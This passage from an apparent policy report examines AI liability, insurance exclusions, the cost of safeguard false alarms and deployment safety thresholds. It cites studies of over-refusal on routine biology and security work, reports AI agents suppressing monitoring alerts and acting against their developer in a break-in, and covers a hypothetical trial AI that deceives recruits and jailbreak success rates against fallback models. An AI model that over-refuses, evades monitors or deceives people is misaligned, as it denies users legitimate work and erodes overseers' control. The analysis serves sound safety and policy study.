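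Weil proposes charging companies for disasters that almost happened. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the system has shown it will deceive people to finish a task, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do far more harm. Weil would have the court add *punitive damages*, a payment beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the risk of the larger disaster.

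Whether this works depends on how many near misses there are. If a $1 trillion disaster comes with 1,000 near misses, punitive damages of $1 billion in each case would add up to the full cost. If there are only 10, the damages in each case would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that regulators might have to approve models in advance if near misses are rare.

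Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, raises other objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). No court has used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. The damages would also send developers a noisy signal, which seems to me the most serious problem. A jury would have to guess the same probability that changed the answer so much in the earlier table, so one jury might reasonably award a hundred times as much as another for the same near miss.

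Companies might also learn to avoid near misses without becoming safer. For example, a developer could train its models not to commit small, visible deceptions but leave the underlying flaw in place. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and proposes basing damages on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The jury would then have to estimate another unknown.

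### The case against strict liability

Weil argues that strict liability would slow AI development only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. This would be right if developers and their customers received all the benefits. But an AI research tool might be worth $20 million a year to them, give other people $80 million in benefits through cheaper medicines, and cause $30 million in expected harm. Society would gain a net $70 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million and withdraw the tool. A subsidy could fix this without weakening the incentive for safety, but governments would have to measure the benefits to set it at the right level.

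Historical evidence also suggests that liability can go wrong. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes how expanding liability caused a panic in the American insurance market by the 1980s. Vaccine makers, day care providers and many others could not afford insurance, or could not get it at all, because nobody could predict what courts would award. Ball also notes that the great majority of injury cases end in dismissal or settlement. Such cases produce little public fact-finding and few precedents to guide the next developer.

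Lawsuits cannot address some harms under any liability rule. Weil acknowledges that nobody could sue over misinformation that harms everyone slightly, and that companies might move to countries with weaker laws. The developer of an open-weight model might be liable if someone uses a modified copy to do harm. But if releasing the model leads a competitor to rush out an unsafe product, that product's victims could not plausibly sue the model's developer.

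Under the compromise used for nuclear power, the operator pays regardless of fault, but only up to a limit. Trout recommends something similar for AI catastrophes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), because insurers can cover a limited loss more easily than an unlimited one. Weil objects that a limit makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters. Trout argues that a company's assets already limit what it can pay. That is true of a small startup, but for a company worth trillions of dollars, a $20 billion limit would remove a large part of the incentive liability is meant to create.

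### Insurers pull back

Insurance can improve safety if insurers charge careful companies less, as they charge less to cover buildings with sprinklers. It can also make companies careless, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Which effect is stronger depends on whether insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones.

Many insurers currently don't charge for AI risk. Most AI losses fall under "silent coverage," meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that nearly half of underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

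Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of liability policy. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, followed with three exclusions for generative AI. They took effect in January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest removes a standard business policy's coverage for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that nobody knew how many would adopt them. Some may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

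One reason for caution is that many customers could suffer losses at once. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $100 million every year and can plan for it. If all the customers use the same model and one flaw would hit them together, as in the common-cause failures described in the previous section, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100, on average.

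An insurance exclusion makes a business that uses AI pay for its own accidents, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. But if the business can't pay, the victims may receive nothing. The largest disasters were mostly uninsured already. Trout found that ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### The lawsuits of 2026

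On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Florida had sued in June, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of cases. The states' main charge is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The complaints allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, even though it assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

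OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect," as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The evidence on filters and jailbreaks shows that the second point is correct, but it isn't a defense against a charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told its customers. A company can reduce its risk of such a charge by promising less, without making its product safer.

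The amounts at stake may have little to do with how much harm was done. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted 100,000 conversations as violations, the penalty could reach $1 billion whether the conversations had hurt 10 people or 10,000. Settlements can also be large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the October suits followed an $18 billion agreement by Meta over children's safety.

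California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance," a legal term for something that endangers the public at large, and alleges that it knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

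The break-in resembles Weil's near misses, since the known damage was modest and the agents acted against their developer's wishes. But California is asking for OpenAI's gains, not the expected cost of a worse attack. If OpenAI made little money from the tests, the payment could be small even if the danger was great. The court order might do more, because it could require specific safeguards.

The suits also rely partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The October complaints cite its admissions about Hugging Face, and Bonta cites its report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves report fewer than 2% of AI incidents. If candid reports mainly give plaintiffs evidence, companies could report an even smaller share, and outsiders would know even less about what failures cost.

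## Can safeguards themselves do harm?

The lawsuits against OpenAI are mostly about dangers that safeguards missed. False alarms, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request, seldom end up in court, partly because people who get no answer can't tell how much it would have helped them. But even a very accurate filter can block hundreds of harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

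Suppose one request in 100,000 to a chatbot is dangerous, and a filter flags 99% of the dangerous requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. In 10 million requests, we would expect the following:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 50,000 |
| Passed | 1 | About 9,950,000 |

Only 99 of the roughly 50,100 flagged requests are dangerous, or about one in 500. The filter is 198 times as likely to flag a dangerous request as a harmless one, but harmless requests are 100,000 times as common. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the dangerous share of flagged requests to about one in 50.

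The *base rate* is the share of requests that are dangerous before any filtering. Outsiders have little idea what it is for real chatbots, and even the companies can't always tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity but could not be certain whether the scientists meant harm or were doing legitimate research.

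### When is blocking worth it?

Five hundred false alarms may be a small price for stopping a weapon and a large one for stopping a rude joke. To compare the two errors, let *q* be the probability that answering a request would lead to harm. Let *L* be the loss that blocking avoids if the request is harmful, and *B* the benefit that it destroys if the request is harmless. Answering then has an expected cost of *q* × *L*, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *B*. Blocking is the better choice when

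*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

which rearranges to

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

For the flagged requests in the example, *q* is about 0.2%. If a dangerous answer would cost society $10 million, roughly the value of one statistical life, blocking is right as long as the average harmless answer is worth less than about $19,800. If a dangerous answer would cost only $1,000, that limit falls to $1.98, and the same filter may do more harm than good.

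*L* is usually the hardest quantity to estimate because it is the loss that blocking avoids, not the total harm of the attack. If the attacker can get the same answer from a less protected model, blocking avoids almost none of that harm, however severe.

The rule also leaves out the options between answering and blocking. An operator can pass the request to a weaker model, so a harmless user loses only some quality. It can also check who is asking, since *q* is lower for a hospital laboratory than for an anonymous account. Sending every flagged request to a human reviewer is less promising. At two minutes each, the 50,100 requests in the example would take 1,670 hours to review, and reviewers who rarely see a real danger tend to lose focus.

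The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them. The blocked user loses *B*, while the safeguard mostly protects strangers. A company that fears lawsuits more than losing customers may block far more than the rule justifies.

### When the blocked answer is the warning

Amer and colleagues object to treating *B* as convenience and *L* as safety, because a blocked answer may be the warning or remedy that somebody needs. A research tool might withhold a hypothesis that would lead to a treatment, or a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar approach that would reveal a vulnerability. They present these as possibilities, not as observed effects of a particular filter.

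If a harmless answer has a 1% chance of saving a life, *B* is about $100,000. With *L* at $10 million, the threshold for blocking rises to about 1%, so an operator should answer a request that has a 0.2% chance of causing harm.

Amer and colleagues connect this to their theorem about exact guards. Suppose a guard must block everything forbidden but pass every harmless answer that might turn out to be indispensable. If any harmless answer might be indispensable, the guard has to pass all of them, and no guard can do that while blocking everything forbidden if the policy is undecidable. They acknowledge that a weaker guarantee may be feasible, since several answers can often meet the same need and a guard has to pass only one of them.

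Users who know that a filter exists still can't easily check which answers it withheld, and some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were at first completely hidden. Anthropic's apology, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and caused very few false alarms. Anthropic concluded that hiding the safeguards was "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. Users who don't know that a safeguard has made an answer worse may rely on it, when a visible refusal would have let them ask somebody else.

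### Biologists and security teams

False alarms can affect some users far more than the average rate suggests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist could hardly use the model, even though a lawyer might have used it for weeks without noticing the safeguards.

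Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to a weaker Claude model. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter to allow more everyday health questions, schoolwork and clinical tasks, which cut the number of requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and the company accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

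Harmless and harmful biology can look very similar. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether safeguards can tell the two apart. They gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. In one routine task, the agent had to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom. In one hazardous task, it had to plan how to produce a toxic protein that was described only in an attached file.

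Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so a refused task in this set was probably safe.

The test was harder than ordinary use because the routine tasks were full of alarming words and the hazardous ones were worded without them. But a determined attacker would avoid alarming words too. Wintermute and colleagues also caution that the routine tasks carry some risk, so not every refusal was a mistake. Most of the refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could examine the files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

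A high refusal rate can therefore mean that a model is careful or that it blocks indiscriminately. *RefusalBench* (2026), which put 141 biology prompts to 19 models, argues that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly. It adds 15 prompts that a well-designed model should refuse, to calibrate its results.

Security teams have a similar problem because they have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer networks in a national competition. All the requests were legitimate, but AI models refused 12.2% of them overall and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. (Vague answers counted as refusals.) The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

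Students who explained that they were authorized were refused more often (21.8% of requests) than those who did not (11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanation from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The higher refusal rate is more reasonable than it looks, because attackers also claim to be authorized and a model can't verify the claim. The remedy is to have someone else verify it, and Anthropic now runs verification programs for security and biology professionals.

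The models in that study date from 2024, but the complaints have continued. In June 2026, an IBM security researcher said that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post," according to The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026). Loukides had a tool that checked each day whether he had missed anything important in his reading. It stopped working when Claude Sonnet 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged it, but it worked again on a smaller Claude model. In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. The company reports very low rates of over-refusal for its strongest models in other areas, such as users' wellbeing and political bias.

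Some users turn to other models when a safeguard blocks them. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models how a laboratory method removes human cells from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The expert who graded the answers gave 85% to two Chinese open-weight models and 75% to the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one grader, but it suggests that the refusal protected nobody. The refusal also gave the researcher a reason to move to models whose safeguards are easier to remove.

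Another kind of false alarm is a refusal to help someone get around a rule that nobody should have to obey. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when the request posed no other danger. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, which means they often identified the problem and still refused.

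### The cost of running safeguards

Safeguards also use computing power. The early version of Anthropic's classifiers increased the computing power needed for each answer by 23.7%. A redesigned version that the company described in January 2026 added only about 1%. It runs a light check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power.

Safeguards can affect performance more than cost. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of cybersecurity filters that Anthropic had set with a wide safety margin.

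Passing a blocked request to a weaker fallback model may help an attacker if that model is easier to manipulate, because the attacker can then benefit from setting off the filter. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 took place on the fallback model. The fallback does still reduce the damage an attacker can do with the stronger model's abilities.

### Do people take more risks when something protects them?

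In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully, a behavior researchers call *risk compensation*. He studied American rules introduced in the 1960s that required seat belts and other protective equipment. He estimated that the rules saved some people inside cars but caused more accidents and more pedestrian deaths, so total deaths did not fall.

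Some later evidence supports him. Gerald Wilde's book *Target Risk* (1994) describes an experiment in which some Munich taxis had antilock brakes. These taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

Seat belts seem to be different. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states before and after belts became compulsory. The laws reduced deaths among people in cars and did not significantly increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, as they would have if drivers had become more careless. Drivers may respond differently to belts because they can feel better brakes working every day, while a belt makes no difference until there is a crash. Peltzman was probably right that people adjust,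 but wrong that this generally cancels the benefit.

There is little direct evidence about people who use AI. They may check an agent's work less carefully if they think a filter will catch its mistakes, but the studies of inattentive approvers did not compare people who had other protection with people who had none. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same agent and telling only half of them about the filter.

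The evidence about developers is better, because they describe the effect themselves. The message that stopped Loukides's tool contained the sentence "Our intentionally broad safeguards allow us to deliver more capabilities faster." Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards let the company offer Fable to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. These decisions are deliberate and may be sensible, much as a carmaker might fit better brakes to sell a faster car.

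Whether total harm rises depends on how much extra use the safeguard makes possible:

total harm = number of uses × harm per use

If a filter prevents 90% of the harm per use and the company then allows 10 times as many uses, the total harm stays the same and the public gets 10 times the benefit. If the company allows 100 times as many uses, the total harm rises tenfold. The company has a reason to allow too many uses, since it earns money from every use and bears only part of the harm.

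AI agents may also show risk compensation, taking more risks when their actions seem less dangerous. The newer Claude models perhaps did this when they recognized that Anthropic's simulated incidents were not real. A sandbox limits the harm an agent's mistakes can do, but an agent that believes it is in one may act more recklessly, which could be disastrous if it is wrong.

### The doomed climber

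Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that imperfect safeguards could make an AI catastrophe worse even if everyone stays careful. They present the argument as apparently sound but its conclusion as highly implausible, and challenge readers to find the false premise.

They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, and if she falls from higher up, she may die, so a friend who understood the situation would refuse. The version for AI has four premises:

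1. **Certain failure:** AI will at some point have a safety failure. They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison:** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safeguards than if we don't.
4. **Common decency:** If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

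We should therefore not provide the safeguards. This argument doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments or locking the front door, because sterilized scalpels do not become more dangerous over time and locking a door does not make burglars more powerful.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. *Optimists* deny that failure is certain. To answer the argument, they have to show more than that safeguards make disasters rarer, because a rarer disaster comes later, when AI is more powerful. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles:

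- **Bottlenecking:** Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, which limits how reliable it can be.
- **The perfection barrier:** Each further step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without any precision.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** If AI improves both safety and the capacity for harm, the balance between them will vary, and one bad moment is enough. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. The later Luthor first gets the upper hand, the worse the disaster.

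*Mitigators* accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug, but they doubt it would be enough in the worst cases, because the same three obstacles apply and deaths cannot be reversed.

Mitigation may also change when failures happen. Suppose damage grows with the square of the time before failure, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes failure equally likely in year 5 and year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the expected damage rises to (25 + 225) / 2 = 125 units. Whenever damage grows at an increasing rate, making the date less predictable without changing the average raises the expected damage.

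*Holists* look beyond the first failure. Some hope that a serious failure would teach people more than a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly. Other holists expect AI's benefits to outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider relying on this a dangerous gamble.

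Holists can also point to cases where the later disasters will happen anyway. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but we should obviously do it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that an AI catastrophe is not certain in this way, and that preventing small accidents might bring it closer by making AI look safe and attracting investment. They concede that the overall effect is complicated.

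### Is failure certain?

The theorems about imperfect guards show that some guards must make mistakes. They do not show that a mistake will kill 10,000 people, so they do not establish the first premise. The premise is more plausible over very long periods. If the annual chance of such a disaster never falls below 1%, the chance of at least one is at least 63% over a century and over 99% over 500 years. But if the annual chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of one ever happening is only about 19%. Bottlenecking is a reason to expect a lower limit on the annual chance, but Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate that limit.

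Two of them, Cappelen and Hawthorne, make a weaker claim in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper they wrote with Simon Goldstein about how humanity might survive advanced AI. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that they have not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their arguments lower the probability that training AI to share human values will succeed, but do not prove that it will fail. This weaker claim doesn't contradict the climbing argument, since AI could kill 10,000 people without destroying humanity, but it is far from a claim of certainty.

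The argument can hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose an AI failure would kill 20,000 people next year, and the number doubles every year. A safeguard that delays the failure by four years raises the death toll to 320,000. If failure is certain without the safeguard, the safeguard must cut the chance of failure to below one in 16 to reduce expected deaths. But if the toll grows by 10% a year, it reaches only about 29,300, and cutting the chance of failure to two in three is enough. The conclusion depends on how fast the toll grows and how much the safeguard reduces the chance of failure, and the paper gives neither number.

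### Does a later failure have to be worse?

The damage from a failure also depends on what the AI can reach and how well other people can defend themselves. A very capable agent that can read one folder and change nothing may do less harm than a mediocre one with an administrator's password.

Cappelen and colleagues allow for this in their example of handles fixed to the cliff. The handles let the climber get higher, but she can also grab one as she falls, so they may be a good idea. Many AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. A sandbox, an access limit or a monitor that blocks deletions can prevent some failures and limit the damage from others. Trained refusal is closer to chalk, because it offers no protection once somebody gets past it.

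### Do safeguards make AI more powerful?

Anthropic's account of its biology filter supports the comparison premise, because the filter let the company release a stronger model earlier. But without the filter, the release would have been delayed by only weeks or months, which would make little difference to how powerful AI is when it first fails. Safeguards can also slow AI down, as the lower benchmark scores and blocked biologists show. An enforced ban on building more powerful systems would stop the climb altogether, leaving the climber at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of research as one possible consequence of their argument.

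A more serious problem is what happens after the first failure. A climber who breaks a leg stops climbing, but an industry might carry on. Suppose the toll of an AI disaster again starts at 20,000 and doubles every year, whatever safeguards exist. With safeguards, the first disaster comes in year 5 and kills 320,000 people. Without them, there is one every year, and the total after five years is

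20,000 + 40,000 + 80,000 + 160,000 + 320,000 = 620,000

The first failure is much smaller without safeguards, but almost twice as many people die. Applying the same reasoning to each climb does not help, because refusing the chalk made none of the later falls less severe. Here, as in the village case, a smaller first disaster does not mean a better outcome, so the second premise is false even though the third is true. The argument works only if an early failure stops AI development or slows it considerably.

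A small failure may be less likely than a large one to end all climbing. Cappelen and colleagues consider the possibility that only a severe failure would do so. They call this hope somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

### Is it wrong to let accidents happen?

*AI Survival Stories* suggests that early accidents might stop AI development by frightening the public into supporting a ban on dangerous research. Preventing accidents could therefore make a ban less likely. Among other objections, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt in *Automation and Its Discontents* that it is morally acceptable to make serious accidents much more likely in order to win support for a ban that might never come and might not be necessary.

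Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous AI might give no warning at all if it behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed. They add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident would have trouble getting anyone to listen to them afterward.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they propose using accidents that happen, not causing them. They add that they don't support allowing accidents either, in the morally important sense, which applies mainly when someone we would ordinarily expect to help knows they could have prevented the accident.

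This is a reasonable defense of campaigning after an accident, but it does not help the argument about the climber. Her friend knows the chalk would prevent the fall at four feet and withholds it for that reason. Similarly, we would ordinarily expect a developer to use a filter it knows would stop an attack. Leaving the filter out so that an early disaster can prevent a later one counts as allowing the early disaster under their own definition.

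The fourth premise, common decency, is only about whether things go better or worse overall. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers reject it as a general rule, for example because of promises, but they call rejecting it "a bit desperate" as a way out of the argument. It seems less desperate when following the premise means 10,000 deaths. The climber would at least have survived because her friend refused, whereas the people who died in an early AI disaster would gain nothing from the later one it prevented, and nobody would have asked them.

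## How safe is safe enough to deploy?

A company that waited for a perfect safeguard would never release anything. Other industries have the same problem, so regulators let airliners fly and reactors run knowing that some will fail. In several fields, regulators have set explicit limits on how often failures may happen.

### Failure targets

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe want each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They worked backward from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

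(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was a guess, so the target is less scientific than it looks. It is still useful, because the designer of a single part can use it to work out how good that part has to be.

American nuclear regulators based their safety goal on the risks people already face. Under their 1986 policy, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of dying in an accident. Nobody can measure an increase that small, so regulators also use a simpler target of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

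The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone wrecked five cores, or one per 4,000 years of operation. Four of the five were outside the United States, so this rate doesn't show that American plants miss their target, but it is a reason to be suspicious of very low calculated rates.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safeguards into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a safeguard that acts only when something goes wrong, the level depends on how often it fails when needed.

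| Level | Chance of failure each time it is needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the owner can tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. The shutoff valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, so it has to meet SIL 3. The required level depends on the tolerable accident rate, so somebody has to choose that rate first.

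### As low as reasonably practicable

British law also requires employers to keep reducing risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the earlier example of a company choosing safeguards, a third review of every answer cost $5 million a year and prevented $3 million of harm, so society was better off without it. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than twice the benefit, the company would have to pay for the review, because $5 million is less than twice $3 million. The law sets no fixed multiple, and regulators expect a larger one when the danger is greater.

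The duty applies between two limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in nearly all cases. Below one in a million, it generally asks for no further safety measures.

ALARP is attractive for AI because its standard rises as safeguards get cheaper. A company might have argued that the computing cost of Anthropic's first classifiers was disproportionate to the benefit, but it could hardly argue this about the later version, which is far cheaper to run. Similarly, SpaceXAI would have trouble arguing that making Grok 4.5 harder to jailbreak was impracticable, when two competitors had raised the cost of finding a universal jailbreak more than 200-fold.

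The monitoring system in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is a harder case. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and OpenAI decided to use it after the Hugging Face break-in. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company that refused to run such a system would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the danger, which requires some estimate of the danger.

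### Can AI borrow these numbers?

Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate because thousands of similar valves have been in use for years, everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, and the pressure in the tank doesn't adapt to get past the valve. Even in aviation, regulators require software developers to follow procedures that get stricter as the consequences of an error get worse, instead of asking for a failure rate.

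That approach depends on classifying the consequences correctly. Boeing did not class unintended activation of new flight-control software on the 737 MAX as catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would react within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Some AI failures, such as a crashed filter or a robotaxi misreading a traffic signal, resemble a faulty valve, but misuse does not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's miss rate of 8.5% would fall within SIL 1, while Sol's 41% would be too high for any level. But unlike the pressure in a tank, an attacker can change methods and try again, and 10 independent attempts at 8.5% each give a 59% chance of getting through at least once.

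The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because Astra's refusals are only one layer of protection and the company also runs classifiers and monitors. To assign a level to the whole system, OpenAI would need to know how often all the layers fail together, and against whom.

A limit on disasters would be easier to state. HSE considers an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds one in 5,000 a year. In the simplified safety case earlier, an AI system caused an expected 0.2 extra successful attacks a year. If each attack killed 50 people, the risk would be 1,000 times HSE's limit. The safety case's figures were invented, but a real developer could do the same calculation, and critics could then argue about its inputs. The result would be very uncertain, but I think it would be more informative than the word "acceptable" alone.

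### Safer than what it replaces

One way to avoid choosing an absolute safety threshold is to compare the new system with what people use now. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

In Kalra and Groves's model, releasing self-driving cars early saves some lives immediately and helps the cars improve faster, because they learn from the miles they drive. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of the futures they examined, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

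Kalra and Groves acknowledge that their model can't predict how the public would respond. If early crashes frightened people into banning the cars, releasing them when they are 10% safer than human drivers could lead to more deaths.

Waymo's record is good evidence that driverless cars can be much safer than people. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. According to its safety data, they had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo published these data itself, but serious crashes are hard to hide, and American companies have to report them to the federal government.

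The evidence on deaths alone was much weaker. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers by this measure, and Waymo had driven less than half of that.

The record does not show whether Kalra and Groves were right about early release. Waymo spent years testing with people behind the wheel, and its cars seem to have met the strictest of the three standards, at least for serious injuries. We don't know how many more or fewer people would have died if Waymo had launched earlier at a lower standard.

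A crash comparison also leaves out harms that human drivers rarely cause. During the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, a delay that crash statistics don't count. Regulators can record new kinds of harm separately, but only if someone thinks to look for them.

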